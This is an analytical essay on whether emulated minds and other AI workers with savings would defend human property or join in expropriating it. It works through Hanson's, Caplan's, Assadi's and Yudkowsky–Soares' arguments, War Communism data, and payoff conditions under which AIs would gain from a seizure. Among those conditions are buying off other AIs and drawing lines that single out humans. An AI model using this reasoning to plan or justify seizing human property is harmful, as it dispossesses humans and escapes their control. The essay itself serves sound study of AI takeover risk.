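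Competition might make ems more patient over time. An em copy inherits all of its original's values, so the half-relatedness in Rogers' argument disappears. A reader of Hanson's blog objected that people discount the future mainly because they age, which would also apply to minds that reproduce by copying. There is some evidence that selection has made humans more patient. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, Radoslav Stefanski and Alex Trew attribute the centuries-long fall in interest rates to patient people having more children and passing on their patience. They use a calibrated model to separate this effect from others, so the conclusion depends on the model being roughly right.

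Selection would give clans that reinvest more a substantial advantage, but less patient clans would still be around at the end of the em era Hanson describes. Suppose two clans start out equally wealthy. One reinvests all its income and doubles its wealth every month, while the other reinvests only 90%. The first would be 2.3 times as rich as the second after a year, and 5.3 times as rich after two.

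Selection for saving also differs somewhat from selection for retirement. The clan that grows fastest reinvests everything and ends its members when they can no longer compete. It would own a great deal and want secure property, but it would have no idle members in a position like that of humans. Hanson's comparison still holds because slow retirement costs so little. A clan that spent 1% of its income on retirees would fall only about 18% behind a rival that spent nothing on them over two years.

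It is also puzzling that people don't save more already. In Overcoming Bias' *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson observes that financial returns have long been well above growth rates, so a family or religion that reinvested everything could buy a growing share of the world. Of several explanations, he leans towards the view that cultures haven't yet found reliable ways to make long-term plans, or to stop the people managing the assets from stealing or wasting them. Em clans might do better, since he expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families. In *Long Views Are Coming*, on the same blog, he also suggests that slow ems could take charge of long-term decisions because they would naturally take a longer view. That would give some retirees much more influence than we would expect from their slow speed.

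### Workers who are owned

The discussion so far applies to workers who are free to keep their pay, but Caplan thinks they may not be. In another post at Econlib (2016), he argues that humans will initially choose which brains to copy and what situation the copies wake up in, and that most people feel little sympathy for non-humans. So unless morality or law stops them, the owners will treat the copies in whatever way serves their own interests, and slavery will be one of the options.

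Caplan believes the main selfish reason not to enslave workers is ignorance of what they can do. An owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of them, which is wasteful. With better information, the owner can set each slave a demanding but achievable quota and seldom has to carry out the threat. Ems would suit this system unusually well because they would descend from a few people whose abilities were already known.

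Hanson answered that at Econlib he had claimed only that we lack good reasons to expect most ems to be slaves, not that none ever would be. Most people in history weren't slaves, even where competition was strong. Research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine physical work, and he thinks the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, who don't work under torture. Caplan replied that this research covers people who can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't, worked hard and quickly on a very complex task. He admits that Soviet and Nazi slaves normally produced little, but says the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

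Neither side has very good evidence. Stalin's scientists may have had other reasons to work hard, so one successful weapons programme doesn't show that terror generally improves difficult work. Hanson's comparison with today's most productive people doesn't settle the question either, because nobody can own them.

Hanson's economic argument is that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery. This is hard to combine with the hope that workers will have substantial savings, because pay high enough to let them save that much would also make them worth enslaving. An owner must still pay for hardware and energy, and gains only the part of the wage above that. If pay is 1% above running cost, enslaving the workers reduces the wage bill by about 1%. If pay is 50% above, it reduces the bill by a third.

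Even 1% could matter to firms in a fiercely competitive economy, and the owners Caplan describes hope to get extra effort from workers as well as keep their wages. But guarding unwilling workers costs money. A thin margin therefore makes slavery less tempting without ruling it out.

History is a limited guide here because ems are so quick to make. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson writes that slave populations usually dwindled until wars replenished them, probably because high interest rates made it unprofitable to raise slave children. The American South was unusual in having low rates and raising slaves from birth. An owner who can copy a trained adult doesn't have to wait for a child to grow up, so high interest rates wouldn't discourage owners from making em slaves. Hanson also says that the short-term outlook that went with high rates led owners to work slaves to death,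 which provoked more revolts.

An enslaved em might still have something to lose. Under Roman law, a master could let a slave manage a fund called the peculium. It could include money, a business or other slaves, and some slaves used it to buy their freedom. But slaves could not legally own anything, so the fund belonged to the master, who could take it back.

By a strict definition, a slave with a peculium has no property stake, because the slave doesn't hold title to the fund. The slave might still care about it enormously, and might work hard and behave well to keep it. That gives the slave a reason to stay on good terms with the master, but much less reason to defend the law that makes the master an owner. If a revolution voided every master's title, a slave who held the money might become free and keep it. The slave would prefer the existing order only if a revolution seemed more likely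 to destroy the fund than to free the slave with the fund intact, and the prospect of freedom would count heavily in favor of revolution.

Owners of ems could offer a similar arrangement cheaply. Caplan notes that slave systems often combined punishments with cash and better treatment. A promise of slow retirement would cost about 1% of an em's running costs in the earlier example. Once the em was obsolete, its owner would have little reason to keep the promise, except that younger copies might be watching. Hanson expects ems to learn about their futures by watching older copies in the same jobs. But he also expects them to spend time in simulations they can't tell from reality, so an owner might be able to show them contented retirees who don't exist.

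A retirement account gives an AI worker a real interest in property law if the worker can enforce its right to the account against its owner. If the owner can close the account at will, the worker depends on the owner's goodwill, and human owners shouldn't assume that such a worker will defend their property.

### How the property would be distributed

Even if the average em owned a useful amount, most ems might own almost nothing. Hanson expects pay to be more equal than it is now, because almost everyone would earn close to running cost, but wealth to be less equal. He was less definite in 2006, when he told Hughes that his scenario was consistent with either high or low concentration of capital.

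Rich people today spend more as they get richer, then die and leave their money to heirs with different habits. Wealthy ems could live as long as their money lasted and keep the same habits throughout. Some would hoard or reinvest nearly everything. Hanson therefore expects, in Overcoming Bias' *Future Wealth Inequity*, that large em fortunes will follow something close to a Zipf distribution, in which the second-largest fortune is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size, and so on. By his figures, the richest person when he wrote held about 0.04% of the world's wealth, and the richest under the new pattern might hold about 4%.

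In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell gives a broader reason to expect wealth to become concentrated. Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell thinks this was probably wrong about the past, because accumulating capital made labour scarcer and so raised wages, but is probably right about the future. The em economy fits his argument, since its factories can produce workers as fast as other capital.

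Hanson applies the Zipf pattern only to the richest ems. If it held for a population of a trillion ems, about 750,000 of them, fewer than one in a million, would own half of everything. The poorer half would own about 2.5%, and the average holding would be 14 times the median. The average holding would therefore be a very unreliable guide to how the typical worker would behave.

Even ems with identical pay and habits would own unequal amounts. Suppose again that the population doubles monthly and that all ems save 1% for one doubling time, then retire. The average worker owns less than six months' worth of working costs, while each retiree owns 1.2 years' worth. Since there are about as many retirees as workers, retirees hold around 72% of the savings. This leaves out spurs, who would add a great many workers and hardly any property.

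Some ems would be well off from the start. In Overcoming Bias' *Em Redistribution*, Hanson predicts that many humans, perhaps most, will pay to create a few ems of themselves and give them incomes far above subsistence. These ems would have property to protect and close ties to particular humans. But they would be a small minority, because the great majority of ems would come from the few humans whose copies employers wanted.

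Clans could make the distribution of savings matter less. Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most wages and to act as units in finance, law and politics. A clan with 100 million career workers, each with less than six months' running costs in savings, would own savings equal to about 46 million subjective years of running costs in total. Its leaders would lose a lot if property law collapsed. But most of the clan's members at any moment might be spurs with a few hours left and no savings, and we can only guess whether they would see the clan's wealth as theirs.

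## When a small owner gains more from protecting property than from a seizure

An AI worker with some savings could rely on the law to protect those savings, or it could help seize what humans own. Having savings doesn't determine which it will prefer, because they may be worth much less than a share of the seized property.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), argues that AIs with property would usually leave human property alone. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He would let AIs earn wages, own things and make contracts once their goals stay fairly constant across settings. He thinks that if a group of these AIs took everything from humans, the seizure would damage confidence in property generally, and each AI would have to wonder whether its own property would be taken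 next. Even an AI whose holdings were safe could suffer, because others would work and invest less, leaving less to buy.

Assadi's argument doesn't require AIs to want anything from humans, who can live entirely on income from their property. He contrasts it with an earlier proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, which assumes that AIs will want to hire human workers.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they don't seize the property mainly because doing so would destroy trust in property rights and wreck the economy.

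Alaska is a favourable case for him. A trillion dollars shared among about 340 million other Americans comes to roughly $3,000 each. Someone who owns $300,000 would lose from the seizure if it raised their risk of losing everything by more than one percentage point, while someone who owns $3,000 would gain unless they were certain to lose it. Alaska is safe partly because it holds a small share of the country's wealth and many other Americans have a lot to lose.

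Daniel Filan questioned the comparison in a podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He said that he and an Alaskan are in much the same position, so he can easily imagine his own property being seized next. But AIs that do all the useful work might not identify with humans who do none of it. Assadi replied that weak groups can do a lot of damage while losing a war, as insurgents often do, but he didn't put much weight on this.

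Assadi thinks modern property rights come from the need to coordinate, which AIs would share, rather than from an instinct that AIs would have to copy from humans. His evidence is that hunter-gatherers typically expect a successful hunter to share his kill. They ridicule or ostracise one who refuses, and sometimes murder him.

### What happened under War Communism

Assadi's historical evidence is War Communism, the system under which the Bolsheviks ran Soviet Russia during the civil war of 1918–21. They nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and tried to suppress private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people.

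His output figures agree fairly well with the estimates of the economic historians Harrison and Markevich (2012) in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*. The table gives output within constant borders as a percentage of its 1913 level.

| Year | Large-scale industry | Agriculture | Transport | National income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 73 | 80 | 79 | 77 |
| 1918 | 31 | 61 | 21 | 47 |
| 1919 | 17 | 53 | 27 | 41 |
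| 1920 | 17 | 50 | 17 | 41 |
| 1921 | 16 | 45 | 21 | 37 |

Between 1917 and 1921, large-scale industry shrank by 78% and agriculture by 44%. Wages are harder to compare because factories had begun to pay workers in goods. Money wages alone fell to 4% of their pre-war value in real terms, far worse than Assadi's figure.

It is hard to tell how much of this the confiscations caused, because the country was also fighting a civil war. In an earlier article, *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) note that half of the fall in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. Their later study reports similar evidence from farming. From 1917 to 1919, peasants cut the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces where armies fought, but also by 12% in provinces the armies never reached. Harrison and Markevich conclude that confiscation and rule by decree were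 probably the "first cause" of the disruption, though they say the subject still awaits a definitive study. The argument from timing also depends on 1918, the year with the worst records.

The way the seizures spread supports Assadi. The Bolsheviks began with aristocratic estates and church property. They nationalised the banks in January 1918 and large-scale industry in June, and by November 1920 they had extended nationalisation to workshops with one or two workers. When village communities took over the landlords' land, they often took the enclosed farms of better-established peasants too. A small owner who had welcomed the first confiscations could have lost his own property within three years.

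The Bolsheviks also gained less than they had hoped. They believed the banks held a large stock of private wealth that they could use immediately, but what they took did little to relieve the shortage of revenue.

But most of the people whose losses damaged the economy were producers. Peasants sowed less because the state took their surplus and gave them almost nothing for it, and Harrison and Markevich think this is the main reason the economy didn't revive when the fighting stopped. Factory owners and their agents fled, and the government had to build a new bureaucracy to manage the factories. War Communism is therefore good evidence that seizing property from people who work can ruin an economy. Human rentiers in an AI economy wouldn't be growing the food or managing the factories, so it is much weaker evidence about the effects of seizing their property.

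### Three grades of AI

Assadi answers that the AIs who work today may not always be useful. In the interview, he imagines three grades of AI above humans, with A the weakest, B better, and C very good. If the others expropriated humans for being the least capable, the A AIs would see that they were now at the bottom.

Filan replied that the A AIs could feel safe as long as they did some useful work, because the rule might be to take only from those who produce nothing. Assadi expects the A AIs to become useless eventually too, while still owning what they had saved. They would then be in the same position as the humans, so the rule would eventually hurt them too.

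This gives Hanson's argument a broader basis. Hanson assumes that ems' minds grow inflexible and that they retire, while Assadi assumes only that AIs expect better ones to replace them. Assadi mentions that AIs might also want to retire, but doesn't want the argument to depend on it.

Filan suggested that engineers might design AIs to be easy to upgrade, so that they would never become obsolete. Assadi asked why humans couldn't have upgrades too. Filan thought this would be harder, since nobody designed the human brain to be upgraded. He also wondered whether progress might stop once the most efficient possible AI existed. Assadi said that changing tastes could put an AI out of work even then, because the AIs best at making one year's fashionable wristband might not be best at making the next year's.

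Assadi thinks the C AIs might still leave human property alone even if they know they will never be obsolete, because they depend on weaker AIs. In Filan's version of the case, the strongest AIs make up 60% of the workforce and the weaker ones 40%. If the strongest AIs seized the humans' property, the weaker ones might fear for their own and refuse to work for the same wages, which Assadi calls a sort of general strike.

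Compensating the weaker AIs would cost the C AIs little if the seizure would capture half of all wealth. Suppose a weaker AI saves 1% of its running cost, and the seizure adds a 10% risk that it will lose those savings. A pay rise of about 0.1% of its running cost would restore the amount it expects to keep. Workers with few savings also can't strike for long, because they must keep paying for their hardware. And in Hanson's economy, an employer could break a strike by copying the workers who were willing to stay.

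The threat is much stronger if the weaker AIs fear for their lives. Filan noted that the strong AIs might be tempted to go further, wipe out the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same machines. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could destroy the machines before anyone took them. He also thinks that small, cheap AIs may always be the best choice for simple repetitive work, in which case the strong AIs would have to rebuild the workers they had destroyed.

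This argument assumes many AIs of different abilities, none of which can manage without the rest. If a single AI quickly outgrew the whole economy, it would have no partners to scare off by seizing property. Assadi puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 5–10%. He told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement might be about 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These are personal guesses, but even if they are right, property rights would remove only about half of the risk.

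### The small owner's calculation

Assadi describes how an AI that cared only about paperclips would choose. It might like to own the whole world and turn it into paperclips, but revolution is risky, and it could work and invest and buy paperclips instead. It would do whichever it expected to yield more. For an AI that already owns something, the comparison comes down to a simple condition. The AI gains from a seizure only if

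g > q·w + d

where g is the share of the spoils that it expects to keep, w is its own wealth, q is the added risk that it will lose that wealth, and d is what it loses because production is disrupted.

Suppose humans and AIs each hold half of all wealth, and the AIs seize the human half and split it equally. An AI of average wealth then gains as much as it already owns, so g = w. If the seizure adds a 10% risk of losing its savings, the AI still gains on average if the disruption costs it less than 90% of what it seizes.

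An AI with 1% of the average wealth has even less reason to avoid a seizure. Its savings are a hundredth of its share of the spoils, so its expected loss, q·w, is at most 1% of its gain, g, even if it is certain to lose everything. Leaving disruption aside, an AI would need more than ten times the average wealth for a 10% risk of losing its savings to outweigh its gain.

The result depends heavily on how much of the world's wealth humans still hold. The next table shows how rich an AI must be, compared with the average AI, to lose as much from a seizure as it gains. The figures exclude any disruption the seizure would cause.

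| Human share of all wealth | Break-even wealth if q = 10% | Break-even wealth if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times the average | 2 times the average |
| 10% | 1.1 times the average | 0.22 times the average |
| 1% | 0.1 times the average | 0.02 times the average |

On this calculation, human property becomes safer as humans become relatively poorer. In the earlier example, the economy doubles every month and human investments double every two months. If humans began with everything, they would hold half of all wealth after two months, a tenth after about seven months, and a hundredth after about thirteen. The temptation to seize their property would be greatest near the start. Caplan instead expects human property to become less safe over time, because he thinks ems would gradually lose their sense of kinship with humans. Both could be right, since fading loyalty might matter most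 after the human share of wealth had become small.

Even at a 1% human share, the many AIs with little or no property could still gain.

#### Who gets the spoils

An equal split favors poorer AIs, but the seized property might not be divided equally. The AIs could divide it in proportion to what each already owned, or a small coalition could keep all of it. The table below compares these cases, assuming humans hold half of all wealth and q = 10%. It shows each AI's gain, before any losses from disruption, as a multiple of the average AI's wealth.

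| AI's own wealth | Equal split | Split in proportion to wealth | 1% of AIs keep everything: a member | 1% of AIs keep everything: an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the average | 0.999 | 0.009 | About 100 | −0.001 |
| The average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 99.9 | −0.1 |
| 10 times the average | 0 | 9 | 99 | −1 |

If seized property were divided in proportion to existing wealth, a poor AI would gain almost nothing, and even a slight disruption would leave it worse off. But rich AIs, who would have opposed an equal split, would find the seizure attractive. Wealthy AIs are therefore not reliable defenders of human property unless they expect to share the seized property with poor AIs or think the risk to their own holdings is high.

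If 1% of the AIs keep everything, the other 99% lose and have a reason to resist. But the poorest lose only a thousandth of the average AI's wealth, which is hardly worth a fight. The coalition could buy off every outsider for at most a tenth of the spoils, because the outsiders would need no more than that to accept their added risk.

Another obstacle to resistance is that one AI's effort would rarely change the outcome, so an AI might prefer the law to survive and still leave the work of defending it to others. The plotters face the same problem, but the defenders start with the advantage of existing courts and police.

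#### When losing everything means the end

The condition gives equal weight to losing and gaining a unit of wealth. The two are far from equal for a retired em, because losing its savings would end its existence, while doubling them would only let it run twice as fast.

A retired em might run at 10 times human speed, value each doubling of its speed equally, and consider being erased as bad as running at the minimum speed, one ten-billionth of human speed. It would then be about 36.5 doublings above the worst outcome. If a share of the loot would double its savings, it should still refuse the deal if the added risk of a later seizure taking everything it had exceeds about 2.7%. A retiree with a hundredth as much wealth, offered the same amount of loot, should refuse if that risk exceeds about 18%.

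On these assumptions, even small owners would be quite cautious. They would be less cautious if they still earned wages or cared little about one copy ending.

#### When a seizure has already begun

Only the added risk, q, counts against a seizure. If the law is already collapsing, an AI's savings are in danger whether or not it joins in, so q may be close to zero. Filan worried about a scenario in which each AI had perhaps a 0.5% chance of expropriating somebody, and after the first case the rest had less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

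The added risk also differs between grades of AI. The A AIs might reasonably fear a second seizure, but the C AIs might expect to carry it out, so they could benefit from a precedent that the strong can take from the weak.

### What poor workers fear from disruption

An AI with almost no savings might still oppose a seizure because of d, its losses from disrupted production. If those losses leave it unable to pay for the hardware it rents, it may be switched off, whereas a human who loses a month's pay can usually borrow money or eat at a relative's house.

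In the earlier example, an em halfway through its career has savings equal to six months of its working costs. If its share of the loot were the same amount, losing six subjective months of pay to a halt in production would cancel the whole gain. At 1,000 times human speed, six subjective months pass in about 4.4 hours of calendar time.

The em could limit the damage by running more slowly. At human speed, the same savings would last about six calendar months. A copy with no savings can't pay to run even at that speed, and it depends on somebody else to store it until work resumes. So a breakdown may be most dangerous for the workers with the least property.

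But poor workers need production to continue, which doesn't require humans to own the factories. If the plotters could transfer every human's shares overnight while the factories kept running and paying wages, a penniless worker would lose nothing. This would be far easier than what the Bolsheviks attempted, because the former owners would have no work to abandon. Poor workers would therefore endanger a seizure only if it interrupted production or wages.

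Assadi could answer that even a smooth seizure would frighten investors. That is plausible, but it wouldn't necessarily hurt workers whose pay is already close to their running cost. If AI investors built less new hardware, there would be fewer new copies, but those already running might earn much the same as before. They would suffer only if investors also stopped maintaining the machines they run on, or if the fall in investment put them out of work. A slowdown in growth might mainly harm AIs with savings and AIs that didn't exist yet.

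### Respecting the old because you will be old

Hanson and Assadi both expect workers to protect idle owners because the workers will one day be idle owners themselves. Economists study such arrangements with overlapping-generations games, in which each player is first young, then old, and meets both older and younger players. Hammond (1975) names two explanations for such generosity in the title of *Charity*, "altruism" and "cooperative egoism". Shubik (1980) described his model in *Intergenerational Political Economy* as one of "how to glue the generations together".

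In a simple version, each AI works for one period and lives on its savings, S, for the next. While it works, it can either respect the retired AIs' savings or help take them. If there are n retired AIs for each working AI, taking their savings gives each worker nS.

The workers could follow a rule that protects an old AI only if it respected protected owners when it was young. A worker that steals then loses its own savings later. Let p be the chance that the rule is still in force when the worker retires. Respecting the old is worthwhile if

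pS ≥ nS

or simply if p is at least as large as n. If the AI population doubles every period, there is one retired AI for every two workers, so n is one half. The rule can survive even if workers think it has only a 50% chance of lasting into their retirement.

This rule can work even if everyone is self-interested. The next generation has a reason to punish a thief, because it profits from taking the thief's savings and keeps its own protection when it does so. But that generation must know who stole from whom. If it can't tell a thief from someone who lawfully took a thief's property, the rule may break down.

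Long retirements make the rule more fragile. If retired AIs never died, there would be half a retiree per worker from the previous generation, a quarter from the one before, and so on, for a total of one retiree per worker. The rule would then hold only if p were at least 1, so workers would have to be certain it would last. Otherwise, something besides the money at stake would have to restrain them, such as fear of being erased.

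Human property adds to the temptation. Let h be the amount of human wealth for each working AI. If the rule protects humans too, a worker who breaks it may as well take everything, so the condition becomes

pS ≥ nS + h

With S equal to 1.2 years of working costs, p = 0.9 and n = 0.5, a worker who steals expects to lose 1.08 years of working costs and gains 0.6 years from the retired AIs. Human property is therefore safe if it comes to less than the difference, 0.48 years of working costs per worker. If humans own more than that, including them in the rule could also end the protection of the retired AIs.

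#### A known last generation

The rule fails if everyone knows which generation will be the last. The last workers have no successors to punish them, so they take the savings of the old. The workers just before them know they will be robbed however they behave, so they also steal. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the first, so no generation has a reason to respect anybody's savings.

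An end does much less harm to the rule if nobody can predict when it will come. If each generation has a 5% chance of being the last, p is 0.95, and the rule still works in the simple example. The short em era that Hanson expects need not undermine the rule if ems can't foresee exactly when the era will end, or if they expect whatever comes next to honour their claims.

Assadi's grades of AI raise the same problem. If the C AIs know that nothing will ever replace them, they are like a last generation. The B AIs then expect the C AIs to rob them anyway, so they have little reason to spare the A AIs, who in turn have little reason to spare the humans. His argument works only if there is no known final grade of AI or if something else restrains the most advanced AIs. Their dependence on weaker workers could be that restraint, so it is more important than it first appears.

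#### A rule that leaves humans out

The workers could also follow a rule that protects only retired AIs. Under this rule, a worker can take h from the humans without losing its standing, and if it respects the retired AIs, it can still expect its own savings to be safe. No AI gains by breaking the rule as long as p is at least n, so the rule sustains itself as well as one that protects humans. If seizing human property does no other damage, every AI is better off under the rule that leaves humans out.

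Humans can't easily prevent this with threats of their own, because they are always in the position of the old and no AI will ever need their goodwill when it retires.

The expectation that nobody's property is safe also sustains itself, because a worker that expects to be robbed has no reason to respect anyone else's savings. The theory therefore shows that selfish AIs could protect human owners, but not that they would. Which rule prevails depends on what the AIs expect of one another. Assadi thinks they would inherit those expectations from human property law, which would make respecting existing titles the obvious rule to agree on. This leaves open whether they could agree just as easily to treat human owners differently from AI owners.

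#### Contracts between generations

Hanson has proposed a way to cover humans under the same rule that AIs need for themselves. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal was for humans to be able to prove that AI systems would always have benign values and pass them on to every system they created. Hanson thinks it would be much easier and safer to strictly enforce retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties.

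If courts enforced all such contracts in the same simple way, the practice might become so entrenched that later generations would be afraid to break any of them, in case this led to a "further unraveling of contract practice" on which much else depended. In terms of the game, Hanson wants a single rule for everyone who has stopped working, so that robbing a human counts as robbing a retiree. He accepts that this isn't guaranteed to work in every scenario.

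The payments for loyalty would help in a different way. An AI that expected money from human owners would lose it if their titles became void, even if its own savings were perfectly safe. The condition for gaining from a seizure would become

g > q·w + d + b

where b is the value of the promised payments. Unlike the other terms, b gives even a penniless AI a direct interest in human title. It could be expensive, though. If nothing else deterred the AIs, humans would have to promise them about as much as they could take. It would cost less to pay only the AIs able to stop a seizure. If these were 1% of the population, matching an equal share of the loot for each of them would cost humans 1% of their wealth. But a small coalition of plotters could offer the same AIs far more.

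Humans would also have to make small payments often, because a bequest due in 40 calendar years would come long after a fast em's career had ended.

A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that hyperinflation could wipe out old wealth. This could happen without a court cancelling any contracts. Harrison and Markevich report that by July 1921 Russian prices were about 80,000 times their 1913 level. A promise of a fixed sum in roubles was therefore nearly worthless even if the debtor kept it. Contracts that paid in shares or computing time would be harder to erode through inflation. They would also make it harder for AIs to ruin human savers while keeping their own wealth in hardware.

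## Whether human property could be taken while AI property stays safe

Even if AI workers save, retire and value secure property, they might protect only one another's property. If they took what humans own while the law still protected everyone else, an em with large savings could join in without risking its own retirement.

### The farmer and the hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity, see no great obstacle to AIs taking human property while respecting each other's. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they imagine two AIs that agree to leave each other's belongings alone unless they first negotiate a trade. The agreement need not recognize humans' ownership of most of the Earth, because humans couldn't put up much of a fight.

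Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that took human property would not look like a thief to other AIs, any more than a man looks like a thief when he takes eggs from a hen in his barn. An AI could always respect the property of other AIs and ignore that of humans, and its AI partners would see no contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that AIs could coordinate in ways humans can't, for instance by inspecting one another's minds.

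A forum post, *on owning galaxies*, makes a similar point by comparing AIs with countries. Countries benefit from international law because they often lose less by following it than by going to war, and AIs might recognise each other's property for the same reason. But humans "wouldn't be parties to their agreements".

The hen example differs from Hanson's scenario because the hen never owned her eggs. By law they belong to the farmer, who would be stealing if he took eggs from his neighbour's barn. In Hanson's scenario, humans hold their titles under the same law as the AIs. AIs would have rented buildings and bought land from humans, and sued them in court. An AI that stopped honouring human titles would be cancelling claims it had previously recognised. It would be more like a farmer who takes his neighbour's hens after deciding that people like his neighbour can't own hens.

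Unfortunately, people have often denied others property rights while keeping their own secure. White Americans had secure property and a working legal system for generations while they held black Americans as slaves. The slaves' lack of rights did not make the typical white farmer fear for his land. The courts treated slaves as property and protected their owners' title to them.

If everyone steals from everyone, most people spend more on guarding their property than they gain by theft. But a rule that lets one group take from another can leave the takers better off, at least in selfish terms, if they are strong enough to enforce it and can easily tell who belongs to which group. Otherwise they might turn on one another. The difference between a human and an AI looks at least as easy to recognise as the one American slaveholders relied on.

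Slavery shows that some people can hold secure property for a very long time while others have none. But an obvious difference between two groups doesn't guarantee that they will fight. White Germans went to war with white Englishmen, and both looked for allies among peoples much less like themselves.

### Where a seizure might stop

A retired em's risk of having its property seized depends on how the AIs choose their targets. They could target biological owners, owners who do no work, or owners with old titles.

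| Dividing line | Who loses property | A retired em | A working em that plans to retire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological against digital | Humans | Keeps its savings | Is safe |
| Idle against working | Humans and retired ems | Loses its savings | Loses them when it retires |
| Old titles against new | Everyone whose titles predate a cut-off | Loses its savings if it acquired them before the cut-off | Is mostly safe, unless the cut-off keeps moving |

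#### Biological against digital

A rule that takes property only from biological owners can't affect a retired em, so the interest that Hanson says ems share with humans disappears. The wish to retire even gives ems a reason to prefer this rule to others. An em worker who wants both a share of human wealth and a safe retirement should argue for taking from humans because they are human, and object to any suggestion that idleness justifies it.

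Mixed ownership might not protect human property. Suppose humans own 40% of a firm and AIs own the rest. If a court cancels the human shares, the AIs' shares become worth two thirds more, and the firm can keep operating without interruption. Debts are harder to deal with. If a human's house were taken, an AI that had lent her money against it would lose its security unless the new owner took over the loan. But the AIs could agree to honour all debts owed to AIs.

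Hidden ownership would be a bigger problem for the AIs. Humans could hold property through companies or trusts, or give it to ems they trusted. If a human transferred her fortune to an em that remembered being her, the AIs would have to decide whether the em was a legitimate owner or a front for her.

It is also unclear whether ems would count as humans or as AIs. When Assadi asked whether a digital emulation of a human would count as a human, Filan said he would consider it one. If trained AIs did most of the work, they might agree, and distinguish minds that began as human brains from minds that engineers designed. Ems would then have a strong reason to defend human property, whether or not they planned to retire. But this would matter only if ems worked alongside many trained AIs, and Hanson's scenario has very few.

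Assadi's favourite example of a line that moved is Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the poem about failing to speak out when the Nazis came for other people. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident only when the regime began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. An em that remembers a human childhood has more to fear from such a line than a trained AI would.

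#### Idle against working

Hanson's argument best fits the case where the AIs take property from everyone who has stopped working, which puts retired ems and humans in the same position. Assadi told Filan that a norm of "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" is bad for anyone who plans to retire.

But the workers most likely to favour such a rule don't plan to retire, such as most spurs and any em that expects its owner to erase it. They might resent idle ems and idle humans about equally, and the workers with savings would have to stop these workers.

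#### Old titles against new

A new government might also cancel all property titles from before some date. Almost everything humans own would be at risk, since they got most of it before the em economy began. The danger to ems would depend on the details of the rule.

Suppose the AIs cancel every title more than a year old, and do it only once. If the number of retired ems doubles every month, as in the earlier example, only about one in 4,000 will have been retired for a year. The rest would be safe, so the cut-off would single out humans almost as well as a rule that named them.

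A moving cut-off, under which every title lapses after a calendar year, threatens retirees much more, especially slow ones. An em running at 10 times human speed would lose everything after 10 subjective years, while one running at 100 times human speed would have 100 subjective years before that happened and might not mind.

AIs that had bought property from humans would also worry about a cut-off, because if a human's title to some land was never valid, the AI that bought the land from her might not own it either. The natural solution would be to protect everyone who bought in good faith, which would leave the loss with the humans who had never sold.

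#### Which line the workers would expect

A seizure needs many participants, and each has to guess where the others will stop. An em with savings might refuse to support a seizure aimed only at humans if it thought others would treat the seizure as an attack on idle owners in general. Ems might therefore refuse even if they think human property could be taken separately from their own, as long as they are unsure that others would draw the line between the two in the same place.

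This makes Hanson's advice to mix human and em institutions somewhat more concrete. If humans hold property in separate registers, under special laws and a special court, anyone who wants to take it has a ready-made list. If shared registers record only an account and a balance, the AIs must first work out which accounts belong to humans. They might manage it, but only by looking into one another's accounts, which many AI owners would dislike.

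### Assadi on gradual integration

Assadi doubts that the natural dividing line would be between AIs and humans. Most ways of dividing up the world, even natural ones, never lead to war, and most wars aren't wars of extermination. He attributes the exceptions to irrational ideology, or to groups carrying out threats so that others will believe them in future. He asks why any fighting wouldn't be between coalitions that each contained both humans and AIs or, once humans stopped mattering, between groups of AIs.

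His main reason to expect mixed groups is that AIs' skills are so uneven. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and AIs show a similar pattern, but different skills go together. Assadi pointed out around the start of 2026 that AIs could solve olympiad mathematics problems and still struggle to book a flight. Such examples go out of date quickly, but his argument depends only on the unevenness, which means that AIs and humans would have to work together for some time, inside the same firms and under the same contracts. AIs would not go overnight from being too primitive to join the human economy to being too advanced to need it. By the time human labour was worthless, AIs would own a great deal under laws that humans had written.

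A commenter on the galaxies post gives a related reason to expect the present order to last. The people who run AI companies and governments are rich and have a stake in it, and nobody would have much time to replace it during such rapid change. A communist revolution would also be hard to organise, for the usual reasons.

Continuity explains why AIs might begin by respecting humans' property titles, but not why they would continue. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the If Anyone Builds It supplement, illustrate this with a city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice choose policies by running over a board with options written on it. They also own most of the city, which people must use for the mice's benefit. No one can say when the arrangement would end or what would replace it, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the people would soon have nearly all the power.

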